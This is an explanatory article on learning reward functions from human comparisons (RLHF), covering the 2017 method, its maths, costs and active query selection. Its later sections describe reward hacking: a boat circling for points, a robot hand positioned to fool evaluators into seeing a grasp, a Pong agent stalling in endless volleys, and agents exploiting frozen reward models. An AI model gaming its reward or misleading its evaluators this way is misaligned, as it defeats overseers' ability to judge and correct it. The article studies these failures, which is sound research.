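# Learning reward functions from human evaluators: exploitable policies, unreliable judgements and the limits of human feedback

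## Why learn a reward from people's judgements?

Learning a reward from human feedback is a way to train an artificial agent when nobody can write a program that scores how well it does what it should. People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains to behave in ways that the network scores highly. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method its modern form in 2017 on simulated robots and video games. Others later applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and it is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the agent trains on a prediction of what people will approve of, its training can go wrong if the network predicts their judgements incorrectly or if people approve of the wrong behaviour.

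### Reinforcement learning, with a kitchen table

Suppose a robot has to wipe a kitchen table. Several times a second it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, and sends an action to its motors. The rule that turns observations into actions is the robot's *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. One attempt at the table produces a sequence of observations and actions, $(o_0,a_0),(o_1,a_1),\ldots$, called a *trajectory*. A short piece of a trajectory is a *clip*. At each step $t$ the robot also receives a number, the *reward* $r_t$. For example, the designers might give it one point for every crumb that disappears from the camera image.

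Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that its trajectories bring in more reward. The usual quantity to maximise is a discounted sum,

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots,$$

where $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so that a crumb gone now counts for slightly more than a crumb gone later. The robot starts with more or less random movements, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. Nothing in this procedure refers to clean tables. A robot that sweeps the crumbs on to the floor, or parks its arm in front of the camera, collects the same points as one that wipes them up.

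*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it isn't clear what that function would be. A simple function that roughly captures the aim will often produce behaviour that maximises the function but leaves the people who set the task dissatisfied.

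### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. The laboratory trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose aim, as most people understand it, is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

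The learning algorithm worked correctly here, and the fault lay in the score. DeepMind (2020) classifies the targets as a shaping reward, meaning small rewards along the way that make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designers assign every situation a fixed value, and the agent's shaping reward at each step is the change in that value. Leaving discounting aside, a boat that returns to its starting point therefore gets a total shaping reward of zero, just as a walker on a round trip gains no height overall. The targets in CoastRunners were not potential-based, because they gave the boat new rewards on every lap.

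This kind of mistake has a known fix, but it requires a program that can recognise the final goal. A program can check whether a boat has crossed a line, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether an egg is properly scrambled.

A hand-written reward can work and still take more human effort than giving judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the research with DeepMind, reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward for a backflip by a simulated robot. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height, and added two smaller terms. The robot flipped, but the team thought the result much less elegant than the flip of a robot trained on about 900 human judgements, which had taken an evaluator less than an hour. This comparison covers only one task, and the team judged the elegance itself.

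### Showing, and only recognising

Instead of writing a score, people can show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies the demonstrated actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program works out a reward that would explain the demonstrations, and the agent trains on that reward. Either method would probably have led the agent in the boat race to try to complete the course, since, as OpenAI observed, the vast majority of people would do so.

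However, both need somebody who can perform the task. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) give two reasons why nobody may be able to. The agent may have too many moving parts for a simple set of controls, as many robots do, or the task may require an expert, as flying a simulated helicopter does. Christiano and colleagues mention another hard case, a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) give the example of robot swarms. An expert can hardly design a reward for a swarm or demonstrate the target behaviour, but can often still rank the behaviours the robots produce.

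People can recognise good performance in many of these cases without being able to produce it. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, rank the kinds of input a person can give an agent by the expertise each requires. Assigning a numerical reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting one of the agent's attempts and, last, ranking two attempts. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, likewise assert that evaluating a performance takes less thought than giving one, though they offer this as intuition and did not measure it. They add that a trainer can give useful feedback on a task of any difficulty, as long as he or she can judge the overall quality of the behaviour. The method depends on that condition, and people do not always meet it.

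Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score directly. Instead, a network learns a reward from the person's judgements of a small part of that experience. Even the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, but less than an hour of the evaluator's time. The learned reward is used to score the rest of the behaviour, which no person looks at.

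### Work before 2017

Parts of the method predate its 2017 form. In Knox and Stone's TAMER system, a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. A simple model learns to predict this signal, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted approval. The agent does not add up future approval, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer already considers each action's long-term effects.

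In a 2009 study, Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER agents to play Tetris, giving feedback by pressing two keys. By the third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines, when most competing learning programs cleared almost none. After thousands of games, some of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the TAMER agents ever did. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could get the agent to play any better.

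Comparisons came from a different line of work. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* tested a program that showed an expert two short trajectories from the same starting state and asked which was closer to the behaviour the expert wanted. The program kept a probability distribution over the policies the expert might want, and in one version it asked a question whenever two policies drawn from that distribution behaved differently enough. On a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, 50 questions chosen by the better of two selection methods worked as well as more than 500 random ones, though on two of the other three tasks the choice of questions made little difference. The "expert" was simulated by a program that was given the target policy and answered according to it, with some random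 error. The results therefore show that comparisons can carry enough information to learn from, but not whether people would give such comparisons reliably.

Akrour and colleagues took human error more seriously. Their program shows one new attempt at a time, and the user says whether it beats the best so far. They assume that the user answers correctly when the two attempts differ in worth by more than some margin, and that below the margin mistakes become likelier the closer the attempts are. With simulated users, the program needed two judgements on average to learn to balance a pole on a cart and about fifteen to learn to ride a bicycle. Oddly, in a small grid world, the simulated users made more mistakes when the program underestimated their competence. The underestimate slowed the program's learning, so it kept showing poor attempts that were hard to tell apart, and the users made more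 errors. An evaluator's error rate therefore depends partly on which attempts the evaluator is shown.

All these systems were small. TAMER and programming by feedback both scored behaviour with a weighted sum of features that the researchers had picked by hand. Christiano and colleagues say their method follows the same basic approach as Akrour's, and they describe their main contribution as scaling it up. They used a neural network for the reward and trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, where Akrour's had four. They also trained agents to play Atari games without hand-picked features. Their method used human judgements about less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

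### From games to language models

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in 2019, training a language model on people's choices among continuations and summaries. Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries in 2020, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used the method to make a general-purpose model follow instructions. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was the predecessor of ChatGPT. In 2023, Casper, Davies and colleagues called RLHF the central method for adapting the leading language models in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

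Human feedback is one of three sources of reward for language models listed in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). The others are answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model applies. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that preference tuning gives a model "taste", but that developers often skip it when they train for verifiable reasoning or agent work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, has a separate RLHF stage alongside its reasoning and coding stages, though it uses a ready-made reward model and no new human labels. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data used during reinforcement learning. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for shaping what a language model does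 beyond predicting text. That seems right for tone, helpfulness and the handling of delicate requests, where no program can check the answer, but too strong for mathematics and code.

### What people want, what they approve and what the network predicts

With a hand-written reward, the score can differ from what the designers meant by it. Learning the reward from people puts their judgements between the two. The *intended reward* is a score for what the designers want, which usually hasn't been written as a program. The *evaluator's judgement* is what a person says on seeing a particular behaviour. The *learned reward* is the score given by the *reward model*, the network fitted to those judgements.

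Casper and colleagues write this down compactly. They suppose a person $\mathcal{H}$ whose desires match some reward function $r_{\mathcal{H}}$. Shown an example $x$, the person gives feedback

$$y=f(\mathcal{H},x,\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and training then fits a reward model $\hat r_\phi$ to many pairs of $x$ and $y$. The policy never meets $r_{\mathcal{H}}$. It trains on $\hat r_\phi$, which has only ever had contact with $y$. (Casper and colleagues warn that even this picture fails to reflect reality in several ways. It takes for granted, for a start, that a person's desires fit a single reward function.)

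People's judgements can differ from the reward the designers intended, as a robot hand in the 2017 research shows. According to OpenAI, the robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged it from video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. This could have happened even if the reward model accurately predicted what the evaluators would approve of, because the evaluators themselves were mistaken. The team drew thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

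Even if the evaluators get every comparison right with the lines in place, the learned reward can still be wrong, because errors can arise when a network is fitted to their judgements. For example, if the successful hands in all the clips they compared had closed fingers and the failed ones had open fingers, the network could give a high score to closed fingers whether or not they held anything. A policy trained on that reward could learn to close the hand on empty air. Any evaluator would reject this behaviour at a glance, but none of them has seen it yet.

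In both faults the score rises while the object stays on the table, but they need different fixes. Adding evaluators' judgements of the clenched fist to the training data would correct the network. Collecting more judgements of the hand in front of the camera, from the same people with the same view, would only train the network to reproduce their mistake more exactly.

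## How did the 2017 method turn comparisons into a trained agent?

When a run begins, the policy and the reward model are both neural networks with random weights. A simulated robot twitches on the floor, and the reward model gives the twitches arbitrary scores. Christiano and colleagues train the two networks at the same time. People's comparisons gradually make the scores meaningful, and the policy learns to do whatever the reward model currently scores highly.

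### Three processes at once

Three processes run in parallel during training. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator or game, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the learned reward, $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$. The second cuts pairs of clips out of the resulting trajectories and sends them to an evaluator. The third fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far and passes the updated model to the first.

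The policy is therefore trained on a reward that keeps changing, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Others had already used these algorithms successfully with changing rewards. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari games. For robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy. The only standard setting they changed was TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions, because a policy that has settled into one way of moving may explore too little to benefit when the reward changes.

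Evaluators do much of their work early. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons show an untrained policy. In the Atari games, the first 500 do, and the reward model trains for 200 passes over its data before the policy starts to learn from it. Comparisons then become less frequent, and on Atari the rate halves after 5 million frames. Christiano and colleagues wanted a decent reward model from the start and some comparisons left for behaviour that only appears later. This schedule may not matter much. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested schedules with simulated evaluators in their benchmark *B-Pref*, and in most of their tasks found no big gain from decreasing or increasing the rate of comparisons over keeping it constant.

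| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Comparisons of an untrained policy | 25 percent | 500 |
| Input to the reward model | observation and action | last four screen images |
| Algorithm for the policy | TRPO | A2C |

Christiano and colleagues also had to make sure the agents learned the task from the comparisons alone. Atari games display the score, and a reward model that sees the screen could learn to read it, so the researchers covered the score with a black patch. The robot simulators normally end an attempt when the robot falls over, which gives away part of the task. The researchers removed these early endings, so the agent had to learn from the comparisons that falling was bad.

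### What the evaluator sees

The evaluator sees two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each. Unlike the trajectories in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the clips almost never share a starting point. One may begin with a robot in mid-stride and the other with a robot on its back.

Most of the evaluators were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. They were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what the clips showed. They were not to give an agent credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play.

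*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the four possible answers as buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, and can't tell. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell" and stores every other answer as a triple $(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips and $\mu$ divides a weight of 1 between them. Choosing one clip gives it all the weight, and a tie gives each clip half.

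Ties are useful because they train the reward model to give two clips about the same score. On a walking task with a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues got better agents when the simulated evaluator declared a tie between nearly equal clips than when it always picked the better one.

The instructions to evaluators specified the goals quite closely. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving the robot's centre to the right, and its height was the tiebreaker. In the benchmark tasks, evaluators were mostly passing on a goal that the researchers had already put into words. Those experiments therefore test whether comparisons can convey a known goal to an agent, and provide much less evidence about what happens when evaluators have to work out for themselves what is good.

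### From a choice to a reward

The evaluator gives one answer about a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the chance of choosing a clip depends on its total reward:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

The left-hand side is the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers clip 1. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two sums, the formula simplifies to

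$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}},$$

so only the gap between the sums matters. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from pairwise comparisons. The Elo ratings of chess players work in the same way, with the difference between two ratings giving the chance that one player beats the other.

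Training then adjusts $\hat r$ so that the evaluator's actual answers become as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu(1)\ln\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\ln\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big).$$

When the evaluator clearly chooses one option, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. It is close to zero when that probability is near one, and large when it is near zero.

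Suppose the left clip shows Hopper moving forward and the right clip shows it wobbling on the spot. The reward model's scores add up to 2.0 for the left clip and 0.5 for the right. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the evaluator chooses the left clip is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})\approx 0.82$. In chess, this corresponds to a lead of about 260 Elo points.

Christiano and colleagues make one change before computing the loss. Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. People, however, sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. The researchers therefore assume that 10 percent of answers are random, with both clips equally likely. The probability for the left clip becomes

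$$0.9\times 0.82+0.1\times 0.5\approx 0.79.$$

The loss is $-\ln 0.79\approx 0.24$ if the evaluator chooses the left clip and $-\ln 0.21\approx 1.54$ if the evaluator chooses the right. If the evaluator chose the right clip, training would move the two sums closer together, or reverse their order if enough other comparisons supported the same change.

The correction matters most for labels that look plainly wrong. Half of the assumed random answers go to the worse clip however large the gap is, so the model never gives any answer a probability below 0.05, and the loss from a single mistaken label cannot exceed $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. The table shows what happens when the evaluator picks the clip with the lower predicted sum. The "pull" is the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly the label pushes the model to narrow the gap.

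| Gap between the sums | Loss, plain formula | Loss, 10% random answers | Pull, plain formula | Pull, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.70 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | under 0.01 |

With the plain formula, one accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair affects the model as much as any label can. The correction nearly eliminates that effect. But it also nearly eliminates the effect of a correct answer that contradicts a confident mistake by the model, because it cannot distinguish between the two cases.

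A comparison also doesn't show which moment in the clip decided the evaluator's choice. Every step counts equally in the sum, so the label raises the score of every step in the chosen clip by the same amount. If Hopper moved forward and then stumbled, the stumble's score rises as much as the hop's. Only further comparisons can separate the two, because stumbles will appear more often in rejected clips. The sum also has no discount, which assumes that evaluators don't care when in the clip something good happens.

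### Normalisation and the ensemble

The comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. If the reward model added 5 to its score for every step, the sums for two clips of equal length would rise equally, and the predicted probabilities would not change. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the learned reward to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. They set the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games, which lets them keep the learning algorithm's usual settings.

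Training can fail without correct normalisation. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes rebuilding the 2017 system. For a couple of months, training failed because of faults in the normalisation of rewards and pixel data. The reward model predicted choices accurately the whole time, so the usual check of its accuracy did not reveal the problem. That check measures only whether the preferred clip gets the higher total reward, but the policy also depends on the size of the rewards.

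Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of three reward models, which they call predictors. Each predictor learns from its own random sample of the comparisons. The sample is as large as the full set, but the program draws it with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The program normalises each predictor's output separately, then averages the three to get the learned reward. Without the separate normalisation, a predictor that produced large numbers would dominate the average.

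A few hundred comparisons are so few that a neural network could memorise them. To prevent this, the researchers penalise large weights in the network. They also set aside a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37 percent, to test each predictor, and adjust the penalty to keep the loss on this data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. On Atari they keep only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old comparisons don't swamp those of new behaviour.

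The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the evaluator next. It draws about ten times as many pairs as it will show, taking them from the agent's latest behaviour. Each predictor then predicts which clip in each pair will win, and the program sends the evaluator the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three predictors already agree about a pair, the evaluator's answer will probably do little to improve them.

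### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a programmed reward. They hid this reward from the agents and used it only to measure the agents' performance. They compared these agents with others trained directly on the programmed reward.

On all eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated evaluator, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it gives credit to any behaviour that usually leads to reward. In the conference version, they add that subtle changes in the relative scale of the rewards, or their use of an entropy bonus, may also explain the result.

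Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on simulated comparisons reached similar scores but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved a good deal but never caught up. With human evaluators, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues, three members of the same team, wrote more bluntly in their announcement that in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout, the system "failed to work at all".

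In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent that learned from human evaluators did better than the one that learned from the true reward. An agent that moves at random almost never overtakes another car, so the A3C algorithm, a close relative of A2C, had hardly any true reward to learn from. The human evaluators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

These results come from few runs. The curves for simulated evaluators average five runs for each robot task and three for each game, but the curves for human evaluators show a single run each. One of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. Single runs can be misleading in this field. When Rahtz repeated a successful run on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, the same settings worked only one time in three.

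The backflip was one of three new behaviours that the researchers taught without a programmed reward. They also used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300 comparisons, they trained an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars, although the game rewards overtaking. The agent held its position for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching them. The demonstrations are impressive, but they don't show how well the method would work for an outsider with a new goal.

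### How much people had to watch, and what it cost

The Atari figures support the claim that people judged less than 1 percent of the agents' experience. Each of the 5,500 comparisons showed two 25-step clips, so the evaluators saw 275,000 of the 50 million training steps, or about 0.55 percent. In playing time, this is about 5 hours out of more than 900. For the backflip, 900 comparisons of two 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of video, or just over 1 percent of the 70 hours of simulated experience. The abstract on the conference website and Leike and colleagues both give a lower figure, about 0.1 percent, which the Atari numbers don't support.

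Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the roughly 5,000 labels for an Atari run take about 5 hours and cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage. They estimate computing costs at about \$25, for a day on a rented machine with one graphics card. They conclude that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since labour already costs about as much as computing.

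That conclusion holds for tasks that a person can judge in four seconds. The estimate would be different if each judgement took ten minutes or required a specialist. Leike and colleagues' assessment of the number of labels seems less favourable than the joint paper's. They write that people have to review hundreds or thousands of pairs, and that this number must fall before the method suits real-world problems.

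The estimate also leaves out the work of getting the system to run. The code published in OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* has fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. Rahtz still needed about eight months of spare time and \$850 of computing, mostly because small faults were hard to find and each test took hours.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining the agents. Simulated evaluators provided 700 labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely.

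On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips gave the reward model much less information per comparison, so matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. A longer clip is more informative than a shorter one but less informative per frame, so the best length depends on how long evaluators take to judge it. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that their time grew in proportion to its length. Cutting clips below 1 to 2 seconds saved hardly any time, so the researchers chose about the shortest length at which this initial effort no longer took up most of the evaluator's time.

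Another variant trained the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of on comparisons. Although exact totals contain more information, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues think this is because rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the model to predict which clip has the higher total. On Atari, where they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

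This experiment does not test the researchers' main reason for using comparisons, which was that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring. The simulated scores contained no human inconsistency. If people's scores are as erratic as the researchers found, comparisons would have a further advantage that the experiment could not measure.

The effect of training one predictor instead of three is harder to interpret. A single predictor provides no disagreement to measure, so this variant also picked its questions at random. Any change in performance could come from the missing average or from the different questions. The variant that kept all three predictors is more informative because it changed only how questions were picked. In some tasks, the agent did worse with the original design, which chose questions by disagreement, than with random questions.

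### Does it help to choose the questions?

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), several of whom had worked on the 2017 method, found that choosing clips by disagreement did not improve on random choice and slowed down the training of the reward model. They went back to picking clips at random. The result is surprising because a comparison yields at most one bit of information, and they estimate that one person provides only a few hundred bits an hour, so choosing comparisons carefully should help.

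Disagreement between predictors can be a poor guide to how informative an evaluator's answer will be. Suppose three predictors put the chance that the left clip wins at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for one pair of clips, and at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 for another. Both pairs split the ensemble two to one if we count only which clip each predictor favours. But the evaluator's answer on the first pair will show that at least one predictor is badly wrong, while the answer on the second will provide almost no information because all three predictions are close to 0.5.

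*Information gain* separates the two cases. It measures how uncertain the answer is overall, and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which predictor was right:

$$H(y\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta,Q)\big],$$

where $y$ is the answer to question $Q$, $\theta$ stands for one possible reward model, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first pair scores about 0.48 bits and the second less than 0.001. Christiano and colleagues had called their own rule a crude approximation, and said that ideally one would choose questions by the expected value of the information, a closely related idea, which they left to future work.

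Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared such rules on 12 control tasks with simulated labels and a budget of 60 questions. They tried disagreement, entropy and information gain with five methods of estimating the reward model's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule with which all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. Zhou and Biyik drew their clips from fixed collections of trajectories, so they did not test the rules while a policy was changing. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across the five methods, although some methods had fitted the simulated evaluator's preferences better than others.

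The 2017 rule has done well in at least one test. On the same four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy worked better than choosing them at random, even though it produced more pairs that the simulated evaluator called a tie, so a pair can be informative even when it is hard to judge. Lee and colleagues used a newer learning algorithm whose agents practise varied movements before any evaluator sees them, which may have provided better clips to choose from.

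The results for language models also conflict. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons made by other models. Their selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain of its answer, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in estimated reward. This worked barely better than random choice, and each round of questions and updates took about 20 times as long. The rule did prevent one failure, in which a small model, Gemma-2B, sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are already varied and informative enough for a random sample to work well.

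*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that several established selection methods produced worse preference data than random choice. Rules that favoured pairs of answers with a large difference in quality did better, apparently because the labels for such pairs are less noisy than those for answers of similar quality. This is nearly the opposite of selecting the pairs that are hardest to judge.

The most favourable result comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that still fits its reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Its system uses an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty of the reward and to decide which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, it matched a conventional system that had used 200,000. However, the conventional system collected all its labels before training the policy, while the new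 one updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts and used a different rule for updating the policy. The choice of comparisons therefore accounts for only part of the tenfold saving.

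## How can an agent score well on the learned reward and still fail?

Evaluators can only compare clips of what the agent has already done, however the program chooses those clips. Training then changes the agent's behaviour, so the reward model has to score behaviour that no evaluator has compared. The policy moves towards whatever scores highest, and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish good behaviour from behaviour that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent scores well on its training reward through behaviour that does badly on the intended reward. The boat that circled in its lagoon did this with a hand-written reward.

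### A good average and a bad maximum

Suppose the behaviour of the table-wiping robot falls into five kinds, with these made-up scores:

| Behaviour | Share of early clips | Intended reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 30% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pushes crumbs about | 30% | 2 | 2.2 |
| Wipes half the table | 25% | 5 | 4.8 |
| Wipes the whole table | 14.9% | 9 | 8.6 |
| Rubs one clean spot very fast | 0.1% | 1 | 9.5 |

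On the clips that the robot produces early in training, the learned reward is wrong by less than 0.3 points on average, and it ranks two clips of different kinds correctly 99.8 percent of the time. By any ordinary test, this is an excellent reward model. But a policy that maximises it will only rub the clean spot, which raises the average learned reward from 3.2 to 9.5 and lowers the average intended reward from 3.2 to 1.

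The mistake persists because rubbing is rare at first. A set of 700 comparisons contains 1,400 clips, and there is about a one in four chance that none of them shows the robot rubbing. In that case, the network extrapolates from clips that look similar, and many of the clips that evaluators preferred may have shown the cloth moving fast.

Even small random errors in a reward model cause problems if the search covers enough behaviours. If 1,000 behaviours are equally good and the model's errors on them are random and average zero, the highest-scoring behaviour will typically be overrated by more than three standard deviations. With only ten behaviours, the figure is about one and a half. Downward errors may cause the agent to miss some good behaviour, but training does not select for them.

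The reward model's errors also tend to be largest where it has the least training data. In the usual pattern described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a high learned reward goes with real quality early in training. Stronger optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

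*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), describes how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard on a learned reward for positive sentiment. The model came to steer every story towards a wedding party, whatever the opening. Usually the transition made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Dharna and colleagues think the evaluators probably rated wedding stories as highly positive. Christiano suggests that a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If he is right, the evaluators need not have especially liked weddings.

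The same collection includes a case with no policy training. Rainbow Teaming used an evolutionary search to find prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a reward model judged the answers. The search turned up prompts so strange that the reward model classed safe answers as unsafe. So any method that searches hard for high scores can run into this problem, even without reinforcement learning.

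### Endless volleys in Pong

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues got bizarre results from agents trained with only early comparisons. One Pong agent avoided losing points but did not score any. It kept up extremely long volleys that endlessly repeated the same sequence of events.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explains that the situations an agent encounters change as its policy changes, so a reward model trained on the early ones captures only part of the true reward. It doesn't explain why the reward for winning points was the missing part in Pong, but the reason is probably that an untrained agent misses most balls, so its clips contain many lost points and very few won ones. Comparing those clips can teach the reward model that missing is bad, but little about winning. An agent that never misses then collects nearly all the learned reward, even if it never scores.

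The volleys were a milder failure than the rubbing robot's. An endless rally scores zero points, which is much better than a beginner's heavy defeat. The agent improved and then stopped because its reward was incomplete. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback during training, not just once before it.

### Frozen reward models in nine games

The Pong reward model had seen only bad play, which could explain its failure. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with experiments on nine Atari games, six from the 2017 experiments and three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) added because they are hard to explore. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded games, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons spread over 50 million steps, so the reward model saw play of every quality. A simulated evaluator made the comparisons using the game's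 score. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward model was still learning, although having a finished reward from its first step should have made its task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward rose sharply during training while the game score plummeted.

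The method could handle these games when it kept receiving new comparisons. With some extra labels generated automatically from the expert's games, agents averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. A comparable agent trained on the real score got 42,500 in Private Eye.

Ibarz and colleagues give one reason an agent can exploit a reward model even if the model ranks good play correctly. Since evaluators judge whole clips, the model may learn roughly when a reward is due but not the exact step. Suppose it gives the reward for the steps just before the agent picks up a key. In normal play the total reward is still correct, because the agent walks up to the key and takes it. But another agent could walk up, back away and walk up again, collecting the reward each time without touching the key.

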